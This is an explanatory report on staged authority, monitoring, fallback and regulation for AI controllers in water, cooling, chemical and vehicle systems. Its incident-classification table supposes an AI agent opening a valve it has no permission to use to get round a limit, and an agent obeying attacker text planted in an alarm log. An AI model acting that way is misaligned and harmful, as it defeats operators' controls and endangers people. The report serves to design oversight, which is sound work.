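Switching to a fallback can itself cause damage. Suppose the AI controller is filling the tank at 2 m³ per minute when its connection fails, with the water at 2.6 m. The ordinary controller has a target level of 2 m, so it calculates an inflow of zero. Closing the valve at once would cause the kind of pressure surge that the limit of 0.5 m³ per minute is meant to prevent.

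Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. While the AI controller is running, the ordinary controller tracks the actual inflow. When the ordinary controller takes over, it starts from 2 m³ per minute and, to protect the pipes, moves the inflow towards its own calculated value by only 0.5 each minute. The inflow reaches zero after four minutes. The level rises by just 5 cm in the first two minutes and falls back by the same amount in the next two.

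If the system switches from automatic to manual while the operator is out of the room, nobody is controlling the tank. The ordinary controller should therefore keep operating the valve until the operator accepts control, and the screen should show which of them has control.

### Conditions for restarting

A problem that has gone quiet may still be there, so the end of an alarm isn't enough reason to restart. For the tank, the company could require all of these:

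- Someone has found the cause and either fixed it or confirmed that it has ended.
- All three sensors have agreed for ten minutes, at a level between 1.0 and 2.8 m.
- The connection has been stable for the same time, and nobody is waiting for an answer.
- The AI controller has calculated commands for ten minutes without sending them, and the operator has found them reasonable.
- The operator has accepted the restart and is available to reverse it.

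The conditions for restarting should be measurable. Campbell reports that during the November floods, Waymo's app told riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". That may be enough for riders, but the staff who restart the fleet need figures, such as less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour and no reported standing water for two hours.

A company can reasonably decide for itself when a flooded street has drained, but after the same failure has recurred, someone else should check the repair. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. The ban stays until the company shows the regulator that its corrective actions work (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

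Restarting everything together can recreate the overload. With 20 assistants and 30% of dark signals still prompting questions, the invented fleet can run at most

20 × 4 / (0.3 × 0.5) = 533 vehicles

and even that would leave no spare staff. Starting with 400 vehicles would bring the load down to 0.75.

The same applies to thirty water tanks on one main. Suppose a power cut leaves each tank 40 cm low. If all the AI controllers come back online together and each requests 2 m³ per minute, the tanks draw 60 m³ per minute from a main that usually supplies 30. Under the existing limit of refilling three tanks at a time, it takes 80 minutes to refill them all, but the total draw never exceeds 33 m³ per minute.

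## Granting and withdrawing authority

Before the water company restarts thirty AI controllers after a power cut, someone must have decided to let them control the valves. The company can make that decision in stages, with each stage producing evidence that the previous one couldn't.

### From observing to acting

| Stage | What the AI controller does | What the company should see before the next step |
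|---|---|---|
| Observing | Calculates commands that nobody carries out | A month with no request outside the limits, no late answers and well-calibrated confidence |
| Advising | Suggests a filling plan every hour | A reason for every plan the operators rejected |
| Acting with approval | Carries out each plan once an operator approves it | Levels within 10 cm of the forecast, and operators who catch planted bad plans |
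| Acting within limits | Sets the inflow every minute, at first only between 1.5 and 2.5 m | A year of steady monitoring figures before the range widens to 1.0 to 2.8 m |

The two middle stages use hourly plans because an operator can review 24 plans a day but not 1,440 separate commands.

A person makes the decision both when an AI controller advises and when it acts with approval. An operator who follows advice may round the figure or act ten minutes late, so the tank seldom gets exactly what the controller suggested. When software carries out the approved plans instead, engineers can compare the forecast tank level with the real one.

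Good results at either stage reflect the combined performance of the controller and the operator. If operators reject the riskiest tenth of the plans, nobody learns what those plans would have done to the tank, yet the AI controller will carry out similar ones when it acts alone. Engineers should therefore review each rejected plan before allowing the controller to act alone.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with ASD's ACSC and other agencies, says operators should test an AI system before granting it authority, first on equipment built for testing and then on realistic systems outside production.

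### What a silent trial can't show

The observing stage is a silent trial. The AI controller receives live readings and software records its commands, but the existing controller still operates the valve. The trial is cheap and safe, and it catches missing readings, wrong units, late responses and commands outside the limits.

A silent trial, in which the existing controller still operates the valve, can't show how the tank would have responded to the AI controller's commands. Suppose the AI controller requests 2.2 times the change needed whenever the level is off target. This looks almost harmless in a silent trial. When the level is 10 cm low, both controllers request more water, though the AI controller requests more than the existing one. The existing controller corrects the error, so the next reading is normal. If the AI controller operated the valve, the level would go from 10 cm low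 to 12 cm high, then 14 cm low, then 17 cm high.

An engineer with an accurate model of the tank could calculate this from the log, but the result would be only as accurate as the model.

Records from an old controller can completely hide the effect of a command. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, which reports on trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly ever changed. Neural networks trained on its records predicted the plant's behaviour well, but often without using the settings. Similarly, if operators always hold the tank's inflow at 1 m³ per minute, a model that predicts no change in the level is right every time, and it may predict the same for an inflow of 3 m³ per minute.

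The team wrote tests that changed one setting, such as the number of chillers running, and checked whether the forecast moved as expected. They also cut the model's inputs to 50 of the 176 available measurements. In the end they trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

Low prediction error is weak evidence that an AI system should be given control. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a system saves.

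The first live commands can be small and easy to undo. With the water in the tank at 2 m, an operator could approve an extra 0.5 m³ per minute for ten minutes, which should raise the level by 25 cm. If the level rises by 30 cm, the valve passes more water than the AI controller's model predicts, an error that a silent trial would not have revealed.

### Cooling systems

Google's data centres moved from advice to direct control early. In 2016, software began recommending cooling settings, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% of cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a later paper criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

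*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that at first only recommended actions to a data centre's operators. The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a second set of limits. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

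Google kept the AI to a narrow operating range at first and accepted smaller savings, planning to widen the range later. By Google's own measurements, savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the data centres with their own past performance, so they can't fully separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period.

Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison at two commercial cooling plants. Their software chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and how many chillers and pumps ran. It had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their predicted effects. Conventional controllers then kept the temperatures and flows at the values it had chosen.

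The AI could take over only after the building's operator flipped a switch. The old rules resumed automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no command. Either the developers or Trane could turn the AI off, but only Trane could turn it back on.

For three months at each site, the AI and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. If daily energy use varied by 20% for reasons unrelated to the controller, a simple comparison of 45 days with 45 others would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, nearly as much as the smaller saving.

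The team measured savings of 9% on a university campus and 13% in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned the old controller first, which made the test harder for the AI. But the savings shrank in hot weather and at high demand, and neither trial covered a whole year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one used there.

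The limits needed correcting during the trials. The building managers had never had to write their rules as exact inequalities, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the old controller did things the new limits forbade. Engineers found these errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions, which is another reason to run both for a while.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% in a working data centre from a system that learned from recorded data (Zhan and colleagues, 2025). Recorded data can therefore be enough in some plants, presumably those where the settings varied more. The same paper cites a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control, a conventional method that simulates the next few steps and picks the best command. A plant's owner should test the AI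 against a well-tuned conventional system, because an AI that performs no better isn't worth the extra checking.

### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa (2022) reports a trial in which a learned policy worked the valves of a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. Operators had previously set these valves by hand. The companies went through four steps:

1. They trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design data.
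2. They ran it on past data and looked at what it did when problems occurred.
3. They ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They connected it to the plant, with the existing interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) still in place.

The project took 18 months, and the policy controlled the column for the last 35 days. During that time people only monitored it, and the companies say the products met their quality standards.

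Even if nothing dangerous happened in those 35 days (840 hours), by the 3/*p* rule the trial supports only a claim of less than one dangerous failure every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. Most of the assurance therefore had to come from the interlocks.

Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of trials. Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40 °C, and the companies measured 40% less steam use than under manual control. Even a full year without a dangerous failure would support only the claim that such failures happen less than once every four months on average. Manual control is also easier to beat than the tuned controller used in the cooling trials.

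The agents that control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant use the same learning method. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* says the companies introduced them in three phases, optimising one section after another until the agents controlled the core process. The plant's existing safety functions stayed in use. Cook (2025) reports 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less power, but these figures are early because a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

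### Language-model pilots

None of these plants used a language model. The closest equivalent is the six-week trial of Traffic-R1 at ten junctions, where the developers measured the results themselves. In process control, the only live evidence described so far comes from two laboratory heaters.

An owner can't use Yokogawa's year of operation as evidence for a language-model agent. The distillation policy had the narrow task of turning measurements into valve positions, which engineers could replay on past data. A language model also responds to the wording of its prompt and any other text it receives, and it can answer the same question differently on different days. For the tank, a language model could reasonably start by drafting the hourly filling plans, with an ordinary program converting approved plans into valve commands.

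### Monitoring after release

Once the AI controller has the valve, the company needs figures that would reveal a problem before a flood does.

**Inputs.** If 5% of decisions in the tests were made at levels above 2.6 m and 20% are now, the AI controller is working more often in conditions that the tests hardly covered. This can happen before it makes any errors.

Suppose the AI controller normally refers nine decisions a day, at random times. By chance, it would refer more than 18 on about one day in 400, and none on about one day in 8,000. A day with no referrals deserves as much attention as a day with many, because the confidence calculation may have stuck at a high value.

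A burst of blocked commands already triggers a referral, but a long period without any can also mean that the filter has stopped working. If the filter blocks nothing for a month, engineers should disconnect the valve and send a forbidden request to check that the filter still blocks it.

**Near misses.** The tank's trip fails at most one time in 30, so the company should see about 30 trips for every overflow. The earlier calculation predicts that the AI controller should cause a trip about once every 3.8 years. If that is right, the chance of two trips in one year is about 3%, so two in a year would mean that either the company was unlucky or the calculation was too optimistic.

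Granting and withdrawing authority works only if the logs show which actions were the AI's. CISA recommends giving the AI an identity distinct from any normal user or machine. If the tank's AI controller logs in with an operator's account, an investigator can't tell whether the AI or the operator opened the valve. Each record should also include the model version, the readings, the confidence, the requested inflow and the inflow after the filter. A log of only the final commands would not show the mistakes that the filter corrected.

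### Reducing authority and restoring it

The company should decide in advance which figures reduce the AI controller's authority, and software should apply the reduction without waiting for a meeting. For the tank, the rules might be:

| Event | Authority afterwards | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 18 referrals in a day, or none | Inflow capped at 1.5 m³ per minute | An engineer explains the change |
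| A level sensor fails | AI controller only observes | A repair and a check against the other sensors |
| The filter cuts three requests in an hour | AI controller only observes | An engineer finds the cause, then a week of silent trial |
| The AI controller causes a trip | Every AI controller with the same model only observes | A corrected model that passes every stage again |

An unusual number of referrals triggers only a mild response because it will often be a false alarm. With thirty tanks, chance alone would trigger the response about once every two weeks.

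While an AI controller only observes, an ordinary level controller runs the tank. Moving all thirty tanks back to the approval stage instead of the observation stage would give the operators 720 plans a day to review, or one every two minutes, probably during an emergency. The ordinary controllers therefore need regular use, so that operators find any seized parts or outdated settings before all thirty have to take over.

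Restoring authority should be slower than withdrawing it and should always require a person's decision. If a broken sensor caused the problem, the earlier evidence about the AI controller is still valid, so the controller can return to its former stage after the repair. If nobody finds a cause, the company doesn't know which of its evidence to trust, so the controller should start again from observing. The engineer who decides shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the electricity savings.

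### Changes that invalidate earlier evidence

A repair can cause a working AI controller to make errors. In one of the cooling trials, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. The AI learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the AI adapted. Recalibrations did cause sudden jumps in the plants' readings. Cleaning a chiller's heat exchangers also raises the chiller's efficiency abruptly, and engineers several times changed the software that passed on the AI's commands.

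A change in the process can make the limits unreliable as well as the AI. Suppose new homes raise the tank's outflow from 1 to 1.3 m³ per minute. The low alarm was set at 0.60 m to leave ten minutes to open the bypass valve if the supply fails. With a sensor reading 10 cm too high, the tank would now be empty less than eight minutes after the alarm. Someone has to recalculate the alarm level, because retraining the AI controller wouldn't correct it.

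A new model can make fewer errors than the old one and still be more dangerous. Suppose the old version was wrong in 0.5% of decisions and the new one is wrong in 0.3%. If the old errors occurred at 1.5 m and the new ones occur at 2.7 m, the new model is closer to causing a flood. If a language model runs on a supplier's server, the company also needs a contract that fixes the version, because otherwise the supplier could replace the model without anyone at the plant noticing.

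One benefit Yokogawa lists is that the same policy stayed in use after modifications to the distillation plant. This is useful evidence of robustness, but the companies could know it only by running the policy on the modified plant. Other modifications might have turned out differently.

The company doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. It can replay 10,000 recorded decisions through a new model in minutes. If the old and new versions disagree on 3% of them, engineers have 300 cases to examine. The company can then run a short silent trial, followed by a few small live steps. A like-for-like sensor replacement may need only a day of comparison with the other two sensors.

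### Fixed approval or continual adjustment

An owner can approve one version of a model and freeze it. The test results then apply to the system that is running, and an inspector can reproduce any decision. But sensors drift and equipment wears, so a frozen model can become less accurate.

In the cooling trials, by contrast, the model was retrained every day. Savings improved over time, although Luo and colleagues say that software fixes and cooler weather may also explain this. The AI also used 5% of its decisions for experiments, trying actions that looked promising but uncertain. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. A failed experiment in a chiller plant usually wastes some electricity, but one carried out when a water tank is nearly full could cause a flood.

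Daily retraining also leaves almost no time to collect evidence about any one version. If a model makes 288 faultless decisions before it is replaced, that shows only that its error rate is probably below about 1%, even if the decisions are independent. Luo and colleagues instead relied mainly on an automatic score to decide whether to deploy a new model. The score came from testing the model for a few dozen relationships that experts expected, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low demand. These tests are worthwhile, but they can detect only the kinds of mistakes that experts anticipated.

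For the tank, the company could keep the limits, the filter and the trip fixed but allow changes to the model that pass automatic tests. The safety argument would then depend mostly on the fixed parts, which is reasonable if they can prevent a flood whatever command the model sends. This approach doesn't suit a driving system, where no simple separate device can catch every bad decision, so each new version needs much more testing before release.

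Letting software widen the limits automatically after a good record would be a mistake. After a calm summer, the software could widen the AI controller's range just before the first frost, when the controller's record is little evidence of how it will perform in the conditions ahead.

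## What laws, standards and official guidance require

So far the water company has chosen its own thresholds, trip levels and restart conditions. The law restricts some of those choices, but most of what governments and standards bodies have published about AI in infrastructure is advice.

Five documents matter most for a plant. The EU AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023 are European laws, and the second covers machines with learned controls. CISA's December 2025 guidance, written with agencies from seven countries, advises infrastructure owners. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents involving AI agents. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is an international technical report on AI in safety equipment.

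| Document | Does it bind, and whom? | Operating limits | Confidence | Conflicting signals | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes: developers and users of high-risk AI | Developer states the intended purpose | Developer chooses test thresholds | System must tolerate faults and inconsistencies | People must be able to override and stop it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes: machine makers, from January 2027 | Machine stays within its defined task and movement space | No figure | Faults must not create hazards | People must always be able to correct the machine |
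| CISA's joint guidance | No: advice for infrastructure owners | Owner sets safe bounds | Owner sets thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Compare outputs with other sensors | Limit active control without a person |
| October 2026 US practices | No: advice, mainly for AI developers | Define each agent's scope and access | No figure | Check key facts with people and other models | Shut down on unintended activity; leaders approve restarts |
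| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No: information for safety engineers | A conventional function can hold the AI within safe limits | No figure | Redundant and varied parts | Degree of human control is one risk factor |

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties for plants apply to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, high-risk systems in infrastructure are safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants.

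Whether the tank's AI controller is a "safety component" is debatable. The 2024 text of the Act defined the term as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. But one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) described safety components in infrastructure as protecting an installation without being necessary for it to function, and gave water-pressure monitoring as an example.

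A learned model that replaced the tank's trip would clearly count. It is less clear whether the AI controller that chooses the inflow would. It fits the definition because its failure could flood the building next door, but it doesn't fit the recital because its job is to supply water, which the tank needs in order to work. On a narrow reading, the software that moves the valve would not be high-risk, even though software that monitors pressure would be.

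The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A recital says the definition should be "targeted", so an owner who relied on the 2024 wording has to check the amended version.

Having an operator approve each command doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

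### Human oversight and accuracy under the Act

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Oversight measures have to suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so the Article doesn't require a person to approve every action. An operator who watches the tank and can stop the AI controller could be enough. But the Article sets no time limit for intervening. If the operator needs ten minutes to respond and the tank overflows in five, a regulator would have to argue that the oversight isn't effective.

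Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. The system must also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Level readings of 3.5, 3.6 and 2.1 m are one such inconsistency, but the Article doesn't specify how many sensors to fit or how to combine their readings.

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to a confidence threshold. It requires developers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. These thresholds apply to test results, such as an error rate below 0.5%, not to the confidence needed for each decision.

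The Act gives this job to the developer, who may know little about the plant. A supplier that sells the same controller to thirty water companies can't know what a flood would cost each of them, so a careful supplier would let each company set a stricter threshold. The companies, as users, have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system.

### The new dates

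These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed infrastructure uses, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, so companies shouldn't count on another extension.

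A high-risk system already in service on the starting date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule.) A private water company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act as long as its design did not change significantly. This spares existing plants a lot of work but discourages owners from redesigning an old controller, even when the redesign would make it safer.

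### The argument over machinery

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's annex to avoid overlapping rules for AI in machines, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, says manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

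Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules. The article argues that, until then, the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties for systems such as a forklift's emergency brake that uses machine learning.

The Machinery Regulation sets a binding operating limit by requiring machines with "self-evolving" control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space. It also requires that people can correct such a machine at any time. These requirements may not cover a model that the maker trains once and then freezes, because it may not count as self-evolving. The AI Act has much more detailed rules than the Machinery Regulation on the quality of training data.

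### What the seven-country guidance recommends

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate.

The advice doesn't define "safety decision". It seems to allow a language model to draft the tank's hourly filling plans but not to replace the trip. The traffic-signal model in China is harder to classify because its choice of phase can delay an ambulance.

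The guidance also advises owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Delay is a weak reason to add a person, because consulting an operator as well as the model takes more time. The advice suits slow processes and rare decisions, but if applied strictly, it would discourage the use of AI controllers like those in the gas plant and cooling systems described earlier, which act every few minutes without approval.

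The guidance is easier to apply where AI is changing the control logic. There, the agencies suggest points at which a person steps in, based on safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the equipment's state. The tank's referral triggers work in much the same way.

Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's performance drops, and keep conventional or manual operation available. For the tank, the ordinary controller takes over after the filter cuts three requests in an hour. The agencies let owners choose the numbers. In their invented example, a system that predicts generator failures should give 30 days' warning and reduce downtime by 25%, but its false alarms only have to be "rare".

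Under the recommendations on contracts, a supplier should tell its customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and the operator should control when AI features are switched off. The water company could then return the tank to its ordinary controller without waiting for the supplier.

NIST is preparing more detailed guidance on managing AI risks in infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in April in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*. They want it to cover predictable behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, such as an optimiser that reduces its service under adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley ask industry for examples, but their two-page note sets no thresholds, so plant operators can't yet use it to check a design.

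### When an actuator command counts as an incident

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued the ten US practices of 16 October 2026. Their title refers to "super intelligence" because a presidential order in September required agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

According to the National Law Review, the practices define a control incident as significant, uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Operating physical actuators in unauthorised ways is one example. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If a language-model agent controlled the tank, the definitions would probably apply like this:

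| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| A limit applies to one inlet, so the agent opens another it has no permission to use | Control incident |
| The filter blocks that attempt | Near miss |
| An attacker plants text in an alarm log, and the agent obeys it and opens the valve | Cybersecurity incident, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| The agent misjudges the level and floods the building while using only permitted commands | Probably neither, because it bypassed no control |

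The last row describes the failure that most of the tank's limits are meant to prevent, so a plant needs a broader definition in its own procedures. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, focuses more on the harm, and gives the developer of a high-risk system two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The US practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, so they focus on agents escaping control. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That guidance would cover the flood in the last row.

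Plants can still use the advice on restarting. Before an agent restarts, its operator should check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and should test, for instance by replaying the original incident, whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Courts don't have to follow this prediction by lawyers, but a water company that ignored published advice on language models might struggle to explain that decision after a flood.

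### Standards for AI in safety equipment

Conventional safety standards are written for software whose behaviour engineers can specify and check. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, which makes both harder. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses this with two questions about an AI component.

One consideration is whether known methods can show that the component is safe. Existing safety standards are enough for some models, but for others engineers need additional methods. For the hardest cases, no adequate methods are known.

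The other is the component's role. A model that decides when to shut the tank's inlet is part of the safety function. The AI controller that sets the inflow is outside the safety function but affects safety indirectly, because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act. A program that forecasts the electricity bill on a separate network has no effect on the trip.

This division is more useful than a single label of "high-risk" or "not high-risk" because it shows where evidence is needed. The company has to show how often the AI controller causes a high level and that the controller can't interfere with the trip, but it doesn't have to show that the model meets a safety integrity level.

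The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and the IEC have been developing a follow-up, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. Even a published specification binds a company only if a law, regulator or contract refers to it. CISA and its partners warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

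### Rules for automated vehicles

Vehicle rules contain more numbers than the general AI rules:

| Rule | Does it bind? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver present | Yes, in countries that apply it | At least ten seconds for the driver to take over in ordinary cases, then a manoeuvre to minimise risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Yes | The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself; a remote operator may help but not drive |
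| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, once fully in force | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers; a licensed operator for journeys without a responsible person on board |
| China's 2023 trial guide for automated transport services | Guidance that cities can apply | At least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis |
| California law, from July 2026 | Yes | Companies direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official emergency message |

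Some drivers need more than the ten seconds the UN rule allows. In the simulator study described earlier, the slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds, so the car would start its manoeuvre about 16 seconds before that driver was ready. The design is sensible because the car's safety doesn't depend on the driver responding.

Under China's ratio, the invented fleet of 800 vehicles would need 267 remote operators instead of 20, more than 13 times as many. Even if every dark signal prompted a 30-second question, they would be busy only about 37% of the time.

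California's two-minute rule responds to a problem during the San Francisco blackout, when emergency dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo. But directing cars away from an area doesn't guarantee that a car already stuck there can move.

The US federal government has relied mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls rather than a performance standard for automated driving. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that companies were setting their own limits on delay in remote assistance, and said he was working on a bill to regulate it.

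The EU's vehicle regulation also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. Supporting the target through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the 3/*p* rule. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 2.7 years, and ten cars driving at the same rate would need more than 800.

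### Fixed numbers or a duty to justify them

None of the binding rules described here sets a minimum confidence for an AI system to act, though such a rule may exist in a particular country or industry. These rules do set time limits, such as the number of seconds allowed to take over or minutes allowed to redirect a fleet.

Fixed numbers in law are easy to audit and hold every company to the same requirement, so none can choose a lax limit to suit its product. They also help small owners who can't afford to derive their own limits.

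Confidence is poorly suited to a fixed legal threshold, though, because the AI system produces the figure itself. In the earlier test, the tank's controller made six times as many errors as its stated confidence implied. If the law required 99.5% confidence, an overconfident model would pass more often than a well-calibrated one, and a supplier could comply by raising the figures.

A single minimum confidence level for every command would also not account for the consequences of each action. It could stop the tank's AI controller from shutting the inlet as a precaution.

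Making owners justify their own thresholds avoids these problems, but it works only if someone can challenge the justification. A regulator needs engineers who understand the calculation, and it needs access to the company's records. An owner can also count only the costs that suit it, as the water company did when it left out its neighbour's basement.

Regulators can combine the two approaches by setting a default and allowing exceptions for good reasons. Britain's nuclear regulator does this with its default of 30 minutes before a person has to act, and the EU's indicative death rate works similarly. For AI controllers, fixed limits make most sense for things an outsider can measure, such as how long a request for help goes unanswered or how quickly a fallback takes effect. Confidence thresholds are better left to the owner, who should have to publish the costs and test results behind them.
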